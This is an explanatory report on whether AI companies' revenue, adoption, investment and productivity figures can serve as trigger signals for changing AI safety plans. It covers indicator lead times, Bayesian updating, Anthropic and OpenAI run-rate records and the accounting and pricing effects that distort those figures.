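# AI revenue, adoption, investment and productivity figures as signals for changing AI safety strategy

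## What does it mean to use an economic figure as a trigger for AI safety strategy?

AI safety is the effort to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence, including catastrophes such as AI systems escaping human control or helping someone make a biological weapon. The people working on it, including researchers, funders, government officials and staff at AI companies, disagree about how soon such dangers could arrive, and much of their planning depends on the answer. They can look for clues in economic figures such as AI companies' revenue, the number of businesses using AI, the cost of data centers, how much workers produce per hour, and the price of AI shares.

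A trigger is an observation that people agree in advance will change what they do. For example, a foundation might decide to move money from doctoral scholarships to emergency work if the combined revenue of the leading AI companies passes a set amount. Whether that rule would be sensible depends on how revenue relates to danger and how much time the foundation would need to act.

### Why safety plans depend on timing

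The philosopher Toby Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) explained why an hour of work can be worth far more at one date than at another. Research on a specific danger can benefit from waiting, because years ahead nobody can see the problem clearly and much of the work may address the wrong one. Training people, raising money and building a movement are better started early because their benefits compound. Research that must pass through many stages in order also benefits from an early start. Ord thought it plausible that specific research done at once had less than a tenth of the value it would have later, while work on growth or direction could be worth ten times as much. But he cited a survey in which experts' median estimate for roughly human-level AI was 2040. If the date were much nearer, the same reasoning would favour specific research over work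 on growth or direction.

The trade-off is clearest in foundational research. AI Impacts' *AI timelines and strategies* recommended developing and teaching new basic theory if strong AI is far off. If it is two years away, a team would do better to patch existing systems with techniques that already work.

Funders face a similar choice between spending and saving. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by 2027, 2035 or 2045. If it happens by 2027, experienced people who can start immediately matter most, because new projects could hardly spend tens of billions of dollars in time. If it happens later, money has time to grow, charities have time to hire, and even supporting candidates for junior political offices can be useful.

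Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, described the same difficulty in public policy in *What if the timelines are correct?*, a March 2025 newsletter issue. ("Timelines" are estimates of when powerful AI will arrive.) Clark had until then backed what he called "no regret" actions, which help on any timeline, such as outside testing of AI models and better government monitoring of the economy. He doubted that these would be enough if powerful AI came in late 2026 or 2027, but the stronger measures he considered would be harmful if it did not. Extreme security at AI companies would make their staff miserable and slow progress. Mandatory testing before release would add friction and might provoke a political backlash. Loud public demonstrations of misuse could lead officials to ignore later warnings if the harm failed to appear.

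According to *Enough about AI timelines*, someone whose strategy changes with every new model probably has a fragile strategy, and should choose one that already allows for more powerful systems. Its example is a campaign to pause AI development, which makes sense at many levels of capability. This is a fair criticism of constant replanning, and Clark's "no regret" measures need no trigger. But it is less useful for deciding what to do about measures that are worth taking only when danger is close. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND study, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) also separate these two kinds of measures. They would fund testing capacity and technical expertise regardless of timelines, and attach explicit points of reassessment to policies that depend on timelines.

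### Leading, coincident and lagging indicators

AI companies already use triggers, but they base them on what their models can do. In an "if-then commitment", a developer names a dangerous capability and the safety measures that must follow if a model has it. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) points out that such a commitment sets out who will act and how, without anyone having to predict when they will need to. Sarma and colleagues suggest looser triggers that call for people to revisit their assumptions, such as AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own, or AI automating more than half of AI research.

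The vocabulary for economic signals comes from the study of recessions. The Conference Board's *Business Cycle Indicators Handbook* sorts figures by when they change direction relative to the overall economy. Leading indicators, such as new orders and housing permits, tend to turn before the economy does. Coincident indicators, such as employment and production, turn with it, and lagging indicators, such as the average length of unemployment, turn after it.

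An indicator is leading or lagging only relative to a particular event. AI revenue probably lags capability, since a company must have a model before it can sell one, but it may lead GDP. Whether revenue leads danger is harder to determine, and depends on where danger arises in the sequence from computer chips to national output.

### The chain from compute to GDP

The table follows an advance in AI through the economy and gives the main figures available at each link.

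| Link | What happens | Figures |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Companies buy chips and build data centers | Capital expenditure, chip sales |
| Capability | A trained model succeeds at new tasks in tests | Time horizon, benchmark scores |
| Internal use | The developer uses the model for its own work | Occasional company disclosures |
| Release | Customers gain access | Release dates, prices |
| Adoption | Businesses and workers take it up | Adoption rate, intensity of use |
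| Revenue | Customers pay | Annualized revenue, company accounts |
| Productivity | Firms produce more with the same labor | Labor productivity, total factor productivity |
| GDP | National output grows faster | National accounts |

Capital expenditure is spending on long-lived assets, which for AI means mostly data centers, chips and power equipment. Annualized revenue, or run rate, is a recent month's revenue multiplied by 12, or a recent quarter's multiplied by four. For example, a company with $1 billion in revenue in December would have a run rate of $12 billion, even if its revenue for the whole year was only $6 billion. Labor productivity is output per hour worked. Total factor productivity is the part of output that measured labor and capital do not explain.

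Time horizon is a measure of AI capability. The best-known version is maintained by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR measures how long each task takes skilled people, runs an AI on the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the AI's chance of success to task length. The time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. The tasks come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they are tidier than most real work, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the AI can do everything a person does in two hours.

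Share prices have no row in the table, because they reflect what investors expect at all the later links together.

The chain is also less orderly than it looks in a table. Revenue pays for the next round of chips, and a developer can keep a model for internal use without ever selling it, in which case the figures below that row don't change. Sarma and colleagues reduce the sequence to three stages (a capability exists, companies deploy it, society changes) and argue that each kind of policy should be tied to its own stage. Retraining programs can wait for visible effects on jobs, but safety measures should follow capability, since a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous as soon as it exists, whether or not anyone can buy it.

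### Two kinds of lateness

One reason an economic figure can arrive late is that the economy takes time to change. Sarma and colleagues cite estimates that American factories adopted electricity two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector. A new technology can even lower measured productivity growth at first, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months, so AI may well spread faster than electricity did.

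The other reason is publication delay. The Conference Board says that before 2001, its leading index for a given month appeared about five weeks after the month ended. Even then, a single reading was weak evidence, because statisticians revise their data and one bad month may be noise. Analysts often recognized a turning point only months after it had passed.

Both delays count against a trigger, and so does the time people need to act. The condition is:

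signal date + response time < danger date

The signal date is the day the figure becomes public and clear enough to act on. Lead time is the gap between that day and the danger.

Suppose a model gains a new ability in month 0, and that ability leads to serious danger in month 18. A funder needs 4 months to move a research team to urgent work, while a legislature needs 14 months to pass a law. All numbers here and in the table are invented.

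| Trigger | Effect reaches the figure | Publication delay | Signal date | Team moved | Law passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability test | month 0 | 1 month | month 1 | month 5 | month 15 |
| AI revenue | month 6 | 2 months | month 8 | month 12 | month 22 |
| Productivity | month 24 | 4 months | month 28 | month 32 | month 42 |

In this example, revenue gives ten months of lead time. This makes it a good trigger for the funder but useless to the legislature, which needs more time. Even if revenue figures were published instantly, the law would arrive in month 20, which is still too late. Better statistics can shorten the publication delay, but not the time it takes customers to buy.

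Delays of this size matter more when AI capabilities improve quickly. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, according to METR's November 2026 update, the leading models complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace, when a signal appears eight months late, the newest models can handle tasks more than four times as long as the leading models could in the period it describes.

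Capability tests also have delays. METR needs at least one to two weeks per evaluation and skips some models. In May 2026 it warned that its tasks gave unreliable results above 16 hours. The full title of the November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

Nobody knows the real danger date, so a plan meets the condition only with some probability. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* applies this reasoning to writing a book, which takes about five years to have an effect. The essay puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so the book keeps roughly 80% of the value it would otherwise have. The essay also warns that the uncertainty will probably last until events are upon us. Waiting for a conclusive signal therefore means responding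 late, so a useful trigger has to go off while the evidence is still ambiguous.

Using an economic figure as a trigger means accepting false alarms. A traditional rule of thumb treats three straight monthly falls in the leading index as a sign of recession. The Conference Board checked this rule against the record from 1959 to 1999. Four warnings came just before a recession, two came as one began, three came up to a year ahead, and four were false. Requiring a fourth month of decline removed two of the false alarms, but the stricter rule signaled only three of six recessions, two of them just as they started. Economists could test these rules against past recessions, but there is no series of past AI catastrophes to use in setting a threshold.

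### How far a boom should change someone's mind

How much a signal should change a person's beliefs depends on its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the signal if a hypothesis is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. Multiplying the odds of the hypothesis before seeing the signal by this ratio gives the odds afterward.

As another purely illustrative example, someone puts the chance that dangerous AI is near at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. They define a boom as AI revenue passing a high threshold within a year, and think the chance of one is 30% if danger is near and 10% if it is far. The likelihood ratio is 3, so a boom would raise the odds to 3 to 4, a probability of about 43%. That is moderate evidence, enough to justify some costly preparations.

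If no boom comes, the ratio is 70% divided by 90%, or about 0.78, and the probability falls only from 20% to about 16%. The lack of a boom is only weak evidence against danger because, on these assumptions, danger usually arrives without one. That could happen if a developer keeps its most capable model in-house or customers are slow to adopt it.

Changing that one assumption changes the result considerably. If a boom had a 90% chance when danger is near and a 30% chance when it is far, the ratio for a boom would still be 3, but a quiet economy would now cut the probability that danger is near to about 3%. How reassuring weak economic figures are therefore depends almost entirely on whether AI must succeed commercially before it becomes dangerous. Daniel Kokotajlo argues in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* that an AI takeover might come before GDP accelerates.

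The other half of the ratio, the chance of a boom when danger is far, is easy to underestimate because AI can make a great deal of money as an ordinary product. *Finance and AI Timelines*, a post from 2025, observed that investors then valued OpenAI at about four times as much as Anthropic, though there was no obvious reason to think OpenAI was four times as likely to build human-level AI. OpenAI's famous brand and large consumer business explained the gap better. The same optimism can also raise revenue, capital expenditure and share prices together, so it would be a mistake to treat them as separate pieces of evidence and multiply their ratios.

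The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* is a working example of economic signals with rules set in advance. It follows 12 indicators of explosive, AI-driven growth. For each one, the lab fits a statistical model to data up to 2019 and simulates where the figure would now stand if its trend had gone flat after 2010. A reading at or above the 95th percentile of the simulations counts as strong evidence, and one between the 80th and 95th counts as mild. In mid-2026, two indicators showed strong evidence, three showed mild evidence and seven were neutral, including growth in output and in both kinds of productivity. The lab saw no decisive evidence of takeoff.

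Both strong readings, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, came from figures that had kept rising along their old trends. A percentile also measures only how surprising a reading would be without a takeoff, while a likelihood ratio requires an estimate of how probable the reading would be with one as well.

### Four tests for a trigger

The Conference Board judges candidate indicators by six tests, including consistent timing, economic logic and prompt publication. Few series pass all six, and every quarterly series fails on promptness, which would rule out GDP. For indicators used in AI safety strategy, four tests are enough.

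An economic figure used as a trigger must first give enough lead time for the particular response. Second, there should be a reason to expect the figure to behave differently when danger is near than when it is far. It should also resist distortion by accounting choices, price changes, investor enthusiasm or companies that benefit from a higher number. Sarma and colleagues rate capital investment a highly robust signal and forecasts of economic impact a weak one, but their ratings concern how consistent and independent a signal is, not how well it predicts dates.

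The last test is whether the public can understand the figure, which matters most when the response is a law. Revenue in dollars needs little explanation, although a run rate needs some. Time horizon is harder to explain, and METR has to tell readers that a two-hour horizon is not the length of time an AI can work on its own.

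## How closely does the revenue of frontier AI companies follow what their models can do?

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has sometimes earned revenue from a new capability within a few months. But sales also depend on what rivals offer, and revenue at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, stopped growing in autumn 2026 while the leading models kept improving.

### The record since 2023

OpenAI began 2023 with a run rate of about $210 million, just before it first charged for ChatGPT, and reached $4 billion by September 2024. Epoch AI, a research group, collected these figures from press reports and allowed for an error of about 30% either way in each. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, gave a run rate of more than $20 billion for the end of 2025. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*, it was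 roughly $50 billion at the end of November 2026, about the same as two months earlier. (The $70 billion widely reported in September counted sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does.)

Anthropic started later and grew faster. Its revenue run rate was about $100 million in October 2023. By July 2025 it was $4 billion, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street*. Willison (2026) collected the company's own announcements, which show a rise from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion in May 2026. By August the run rate was above $65 billion, according to Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026). The latest figure, $81 billion on October 31, comes from a stock-market filing examined in Ehsan's *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run* (2026).

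All figures in this table are run rates, in billions of dollars.

| Date | Anthropic | OpenAI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2023 | – | 0.21 | Epoch AI |
| October 2023 | 0.1 | 1.3 | Epoch AI |
| September 2024 | – | 4 | Epoch AI |
| March 2025 | 1.4 | – | Epoch AI |
| July 2025 | 4 | – | The Next Web |
| End of 2025 | 9 | over 20 | Willison; Friar |
| February 2026 | 14 | – | Willison |
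| April 2026 | 30 | – | Willison |
| May 2026 | 47 | – | Willison |
| August 2026 | over 65 | – | Axios |
| End of September 2026 | 71 | about 50 | Ehsan; Forlini |
| End of October 2026 | 81 | – | Ehsan |
| End of November 2026 | – | about 50 | Forlini |

The two companies calculate these figures differently. Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adds monthly subscription fees multiplied by 12. According to *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026), OpenAI combines income from active subscriptions with a projection of customers' usage over a year. Either method can turn a brief burst of spending into a large annual figure. Willison repeats a consultant's story about a client that forgot to set usage limits and spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. Multiplied by 12, that spending would add $6 billion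 to the run rate, about an eighth of Anthropic's total in May.

Earned revenue is a better check, and since late 2026 Anthropic has had to publish it. The company filed its *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document for its share sale, on October 26 and added third-quarter results a week later. Its revenue that quarter was $16.96 billion, up from $1.38 billion a year earlier. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that quarter-over-quarter growth slowed to 47%, from 144% in the spring.

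Four times Anthropic's earned revenue for a quarter comes close to its announced run rate in the middle of that quarter, as it should if the announced run rates are accurate.

| Quarter of 2026 | Earned revenue | Earned revenue × 4 | Run rate near mid-quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.73 billion | $18.9 billion | $14 billion (February 12) |
| Second | $11.56 billion | $46.2 billion | $47 billion (May) |
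| Third | $16.96 billion | $67.8 billion | over $65 billion (mid-August) |

The match is least close in the first quarter because the run rate roughly doubled in the seven weeks after mid-February. OpenAI's numbers have had no comparable check because the company is still private. Its earned revenue was about $1 billion in 2023, and it expected $3.7 billion for 2024, according to CFG's *Beyond the AI hype*.

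### How long revenue took to follow coding agents

A coding agent is a program in which a model reads code, edits it, runs tests and corrects its mistakes with little supervision. Anthropic released a preview of its agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. On November 24, 2025, it released Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model for the agent. METR estimated the model's time horizon at about five hours, at a 50% success rate.

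Anthropic's revenue run rate grew by roughly 15% a month in the second half of 2025, about 37% a month from the end of December to February 12, and about 55% a month from then until April 6. The February announcement came 2.6 months after the release of Opus 4.5, but it covered only six weeks of faster growth, which a few large contracts could have explained. The surge was clear by the April announcement, 4.4 months after the release. If METR's current doubling time of 3.6 months had applied then, the time horizon of the leading models would have more than doubled in those 4.4 months.

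The lag between capability and revenue depends heavily on the starting point. It was more than 13 months counting from the first preview of Claude Code, but a stricter test of capability would make it disappear. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that models first reached a three-hour horizon at an 80% success rate in April 2026, when the revenue surge was already under way. Customers evidently began paying for agents that still failed often. Anyone who wants to use this lag in planning would therefore have to choose the capability threshold beforehand.

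The evidence linking the surge to coding is also circumstantial. InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude* reports that about 85% of Anthropic's revenue came from business customers. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* describes a November 2025 survey that put Anthropic's share of business spending on AI for coding at 54%, but Menlo Ventures, which ran the survey, is an Anthropic investor. Coding agents are the most likely explanation for the timing, but these figures don't separate coding from other work month by month.

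A lag of a few months is very short compared with the decades American factories took to benefit from electricity. Factory owners had to buy motors and rearrange their buildings, whereas a software company that already has an account can try a new model on the day it comes out, often by changing one setting. Because the company pays by use, heavier use raises the supplier's revenue at once. Programmers are also unusually well placed to adopt AI, because their work is already on a computer and they can often check a result by running it. *The State of the AI Economy*, by the research firm Exponential View, found that generative AI revenue had grown three times faster than that of any earlier technology, including the internet.

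Other kinds of work lack some of these advantages. A lawyer can't test a contract by running it like code, and a hospital has to decide who is responsible when an AI makes a mistake. AI would also need machines to do the physical work of builders and nurses. METR's tasks are mostly software, so a long time horizon on them is weaker evidence that a model is ready for these other jobs. Even in software, a shortage of chips can delay sales. *Anthropic's quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Anthropic had to buy computing hardware at a premium in the third quarter because demand exceeded its plans.

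### Sales also depend on rivals

Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in the third quarter, while OpenAI's revenue grew by about 50%. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributed the slowdown mainly to the quality of Claude relative to its competitors. Users disliked several versions of Claude Opus, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra impressed them. The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026) also cited cheaper models, many of them Chinese. Anthropic's slowdown therefore doesn't show that AI had stopped improving.

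Then the positions reversed. The data vendor TickerTrends estimated in *TickerTrends Tracked a Slowdown in OpenAI's ARR Growth* (2026) that OpenAI's run rate rose 13% in the four weeks around Astra's release on September 3, but only 2% between October 2 and November 25. (Its estimate for late November, $56 billion, is higher than the figure from insiders, so its data are probably more reliable for the direction of revenue than for the level.) Anthropic's run rate rose 14% in October alone.

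Insiders partly blamed OpenAI's revenue plateau on a poor reception for GPT-6.2. But revenue had been flat since the end of September, and OpenAI released the model only in mid-November, so this can't be the whole explanation. Landymore reports a simpler cause, which is that existing customers had not increased their spending. In either case, a falling growth rate at one company may only mean that customers prefer another company's product.

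Adding companies together removes some of this noise. If OpenAI's run rate was flat throughout October, the combined run rate of Anthropic and OpenAI rose 8% that month, from about $121 billion to $131 billion. But that total mixes two accounting methods and leaves out Google. Epoch AI could estimate Google's sales of its own models only from web traffic and app use, and its estimate of revenue per user could be up to five times too high or too low.

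### Turning revenue growth into a date

To estimate when AI will transform the economy, some forecasters have calculated when AI revenue would reach a given share of GDP if it kept growing as fast as it has been.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, worked through a version in 2025. He put AI company revenue that year at about $20 billion, with half of it in the United States, and noted that it had roughly tripled each year. Since customers gain more from AI than they pay for it, he assumed that the effect on GDP might be ten times revenue. An effect equal to 20% of US GDP, or about $6 trillion, would then require $600 billion in US revenue. That is 60 times the starting figure of $10 billion. In general:

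years needed = ln(target revenue ÷ current revenue) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor)

If revenue triples each year, it will take about 3.7 years to reach the target of 60 times its current level, which gave him a date in early or mid-2029. Most of the change would come at the end. One year before the target date, US revenue would be $200 billion and the effect on GDP would be less than 7%.

Greenblatt did not much like the method. Growth might slow because capabilities stall, investment falls short, or chip factories reach their limits, which he expected around 2029. It might also slow if past growth came from a few industries with limited demand. But more useful AI could speed up adoption, and fully automating a job could make revenue jump suddenly. He was also unsure of the multiplier, and using three instead of ten adds about a year to the estimate. He gave roughly a 35% chance that revenue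 would keep growing at least exponentially and pass $600 billion before 2030. He thought the calculation made very short timelines plausible but couldn't rule out much longer ones.

Repeating the calculation with current figures shows how sensitive it is. If half the sales are still in the United States, the combined run rate of $131 billion implies about $65.5 billion there, so revenue has to grow another 9.2 times. The dates below count from the end of November 2026.

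| Assumed growth | Yearly factor | US revenue reaches $600 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's in the second quarter of 2026 | 36 | July 2027 |
| Anthropic's in the third quarter | 4.7 | May 2028 |
| Greenblatt's original rate | 3 | December 2028 |
| Both companies together in October | 2.6 | March 2029 |
| Doubling each year | 2 | February 2030 |
| 50% a year | 1.5 | May 2032 |

Anthropic's slowdown over a single quarter delays the date by ten months. If growth settles at a doubling each year and the multiplier is three, the target isn't reached until late 2031. Anthropic warned investors that its run-rate growth would slow, possibly sharply, so the rows that assume faster growth deserve little weight. Someone who used these dates to update a plan every quarter would be reacting mostly to the latest growth rate, which depends on product launches and competition as well as on progress in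 AI.

### How well forecasters predicted revenue

Most forecasts of 2026 revenue were too low. Todd compared several of them with the outcome, including those of superforecasters (people with exceptional records at predicting world events) and "AI 2027", a scenario published in 2025 in which AI develops very quickly. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* gives a company's own projection to add to the comparison, Anthropic's forecast for its second-quarter revenue.

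| Forecast | Kind of figure | Predicted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters: OpenAI and Anthropic together, end of 2026 | Run rate | $90 billion | $100 billion by July, about $131 billion by November |
| "AI 2027": largest AI company, September 2026 | Run rate | $38 billion | about $65 billion |
| Todd: frontier companies, end of 2026 | Run rate | $225 billion | about $131 billion for two companies by November |
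| Anthropic: second quarter of 2026 | Earned | $10.9 billion | $11.6 billion |
| OpenAI: end of November 2026 | Run rate | about $62 billion | about $50 billion |

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Fortune (2026) in December 2025 that the company's revenue might well pass OpenAI's within a year, and by August its reported run rate had passed OpenAI's. Todd was notably optimistic, and his median prediction now looks too high, though the outcome could still fall within the range he gave.

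Todd says his capability predictions were too low because it was unclear in early 2025 whether a recent acceleration would last. He often forecast a point halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the faster trend continued. A similar mistake might explain the low revenue forecasts, but revenue and capability did not surprise people equally. Anthropic passed the $38 billion revenue figure in "AI 2027" around late April 2026, about five months earlier than in the scenario. Yet by the estimate Todd cites, events overall have moved only 70–90% as quickly as the scenario described. At least compared with that scenario, the companies earned more than expected even though AI progressed somewhat more slowly.

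Forecasts of AI capabilities in 2025 had smaller errors on some tests than forecasts of revenue. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best model scored 40.7%. Forecasters expected 60% on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, and the result was 72.6%. Benchmark scores cannot exceed 100%, so these errors are not directly comparable with errors in revenue forecasts. But they are a reason not to assume that when revenue exceeds expectations, capabilities have exceeded them by as much.

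### Could narrow products explain the growth?

Skeptics agree that AI companies make a lot of money but deny that this is much evidence of general intelligence. A program that did nothing but write good software could earn billions. They also object to extending a trend without explaining what drives it. Anthropic's revenue run rate rose ninefold in the first ten months of 2026. Four more ninefold increases at the same pace would bring it to more than $500 trillion a year by early 2030, several times the output of the whole world. Growth has to slow long before then, but we can't tell when from revenue alone.

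The objection is strongest against long extrapolations, but existing sales are still informative. Customers who pay by use can stop at any time, and a company has little reason to keep buying a model that is good only at passing tests. According to Ehsan, the number of customers paying Anthropic at least $100,000 rose from about 950 to 11,900 in the year to September 2026. This growth of a little over twelvefold almost exactly matches the growth in quarterly revenue, so the surge came from many new large buyers, not just a few old ones spending more. That is good evidence that the models do valuable work, although a successful narrow product would also attract new customers.

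Total revenue is also still small enough that the skeptics could be right. If the world's knowledge workers earn roughly $35 trillion a year, the two companies' combined run rate is less than 0.4% of that. Even with Greenblatt's multiplier of ten, the work would be worth less than 4% of knowledge workers' pay, which software and a few similar fields could plausibly account for.

Revenue of one to three trillion dollars a year that was still growing fast would be stronger evidence than today's growth that AI can do many kinds of work, because it would be much harder to explain otherwise. But that evidence might come too late to be useful. Strong sales outside software could provide similar evidence sooner, since they would show that buyers also found the models worth paying for in fields where adoption is slower and work is harder to check.

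Revenue also doesn't reflect abilities that developers keep for internal use. Deutscher reports that Anthropic expects its models will soon be able to speed up AI development dramatically, and that the company is considering requiring human approval for some research tasks the models now carry out automatically.

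## How do price cuts, accounting and investor money distort AI revenue?

Revenue is price multiplied by quantity sold. Someone who uses AI revenue as a trigger for changing safety strategy mostly wants to know how much work AI is doing and how difficult it is, but a change in price can hide both. Accounting rules can also change reported revenue without any change in the business, and some customers pay with money that investors gave them.

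These distortions lead to false alarms, in which revenue passes a threshold although AI is doing little more than before. They also lead to missed alarms, when AI takes on much more work, or harder work, but revenue barely moves.

### Price and quantity

AI prices are falling very quickly. In an Epoch AI analysis, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

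Suppose a company's AI completes a million tasks a month at $1 each. The table shows two possible situations six months later. The numbers are invented, except for the price cut, which follows Roodman and Bye's estimate.

| Situation | Average price per task | Tasks per month | Monthly revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | $1.00 | 1 million | $1 million |
| Prices fall 47% a quarter and customers buy more | $0.28 | 3.6 million | $1 million |
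| Customers move half their tasks to a new $4 model | $2.50 | 1 million | $2.5 million |

With the price cut, revenue is flat even though the AI does 3.6 times as much work. With the new model, revenue rises 2.5-fold while the number of tasks stays the same. Customers presumably pay more because the new model does the job better, so the extra revenue is still informative, but it doesn't show that AI is doing 2.5 times as much.

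OpenAI's run rate hardly changed in October and November 2026. If its customers' prices fell at Roodman and Bye's rate, the same money bought about 50% more work by the end of November. The real increase was probably smaller. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) notes that Epoch AI did not measure the average price customers pay, and that many customers choose the newest model over the cheapest adequate one. *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old.

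Developers have a strong reason to keep releasing models, because they can charge a high price for a new ability only briefly. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a given score falls by 66% a quarter at first and by 32% a quarter two years later. A developer that kept selling the same ability at the market price would need almost three times as much usage after the first quarter to keep its revenue level. Slow revenue growth may therefore mean only that a company hasn't had a successful release for a while.

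Price and quantity are hard to separate in Anthropic's accounts. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that the company's revenue in the first half of 2026 was about 14 times that of a year earlier, while the cost of running models for customers rose only 135%. Revenue per dollar of running cost therefore rose about sixfold. More efficient models and chips could explain that increase, and so could customers paying more for each piece of work.

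### Price per token and price per result

Developers usually charge by the token, a fragment of text that is often shorter than a word. A customer cares more about the price of a finished piece of work, which also depends on how many tokens the model uses and how often it fails:

cost per success = price per token × tokens per attempt ÷ success rate

In this invented example, the new model's tokens cost twice as much, but a successful result costs a quarter of what it did.

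| Model | Price per million tokens | Tokens per attempt | Success rate | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | $10 | 200,000 | 20% | $10.00 |
| New | $20 | 100,000 | 80% | $2.50 |

Spending can also rise when tokens get cheaper, because many recent models write long chains of reasoning before answering, and customers pay for those tokens too. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of running the most advanced models rose 3- to 18-fold a year, even as the price of any fixed level of performance fell. Frontier companies sell mainly the most advanced models, so their revenue can grow quickly while AI in general gets cheaper.

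### Gross and net revenue

In September 2026, Axios and other outlets reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $70 billion. In October the Financial Times, citing documents that OpenAI had shared with its backers, put the figure at close to $50 billion. The gap came from accounting rather than a fall in sales. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) says the higher figure counted sales through partners in full because investors had wanted a number they could compare directly with Anthropic's. Those partners included the chipmaker Nvidia, according to a CNBC source cited in Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations*.

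When a developer sells through a cloud partner, gross revenue is everything the customer pays, and net revenue is what the developer keeps after the partner takes its share. US accounting rules permit both, depending on the developer's role in the sale. In Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026), accounting professor Francine McKenna says the test is who controls the client relationship and is responsible for delivering the product. Anthropic considers itself the "principal" in its cloud sales and reports them gross. OpenAI treats Microsoft as the principal when customers buy through Microsoft's cloud, and reports only its own share.

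That share is small. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* puts it at about 20 cents of each dollar. Anthropic keeps much more. 龙, in *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, a Chinese report that draws on Reuters, says that Amazon and Google took about 16 cents of each dollar they collected for Anthropic in 2025. For a customer who spends $100 through a cloud partner, the results are:

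| | Developer keeps 84% | Developer keeps 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, counted gross | $100 | $100 |
| Partner's share, listed as an expense | $16 | $80 |
| Revenue, counted net | $84 | $20 |
| Money left for the developer under either method | $84 | $20 |

Gross counting therefore adds much more to OpenAI's revenue than to Anthropic's. Cloud marketplaces supplied 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). If partners still take 16%, net counting would lower Anthropic's end-of-September run rate from $71 billion to about $66 billion. That fits a complaint OpenAI made to its investors, also described by 龙, that Anthropic's method inflates revenue by billions of dollars. Anthropic replied that it follows established accounting rules.

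Even a temporary mix-up can set off a trigger. Suppose a foundation had agreed to act once the two companies' combined run rate passed $130 billion. With OpenAI counted at $70 billion, the total at the end of September was $141 billion, so the foundation would have acted. The corrected total was $121 billion, and it reached $131 billion only at the end of October. The false alarm would have come just a month early because revenue was growing so fast, but it could have come a year early if growth had been slower.

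Adding up companies' AI revenue can also count the same sale twice. If Anthropic records the full $100 that a customer spent and Amazon records its $16 fee, their combined AI revenue from that sale is $116.

### Subsidies, staff targets and large customers

A developer can raise its revenue by charging less than its costs and covering the loss with investors' money. Suppose 1,000 people pay $200 a month for a subscription, and each uses computing that costs $500. The developer reports $200,000 in monthly revenue. If it charged $500 and 700 people cancelled, revenue would fall to $150,000, so the subsidy adds $50,000 a month. But if only 500 cancelled, revenue would rise to $250,000. A subsidy raises revenue only when enough customers would leave at the full price, which in this example means more than 60%.

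Subsidies can't explain most of Anthropic's recent growth. According to Kahn, about $13.1 billion of its $16.3 billion in first-half revenue came from businesses that pay for what they use. Those fees were more than 11 times the company's entire revenue a year earlier. Running models for customers cost about 15 cents per dollar of revenue, down from roughly 88 cents. These are averages, so some subscriptions may still lose money. In a comment on Roodman and Bye's analysis, Nils Lehr suggested that subsidies might explain part of the fall in AI prices, since many AI companies have been selling at a loss.

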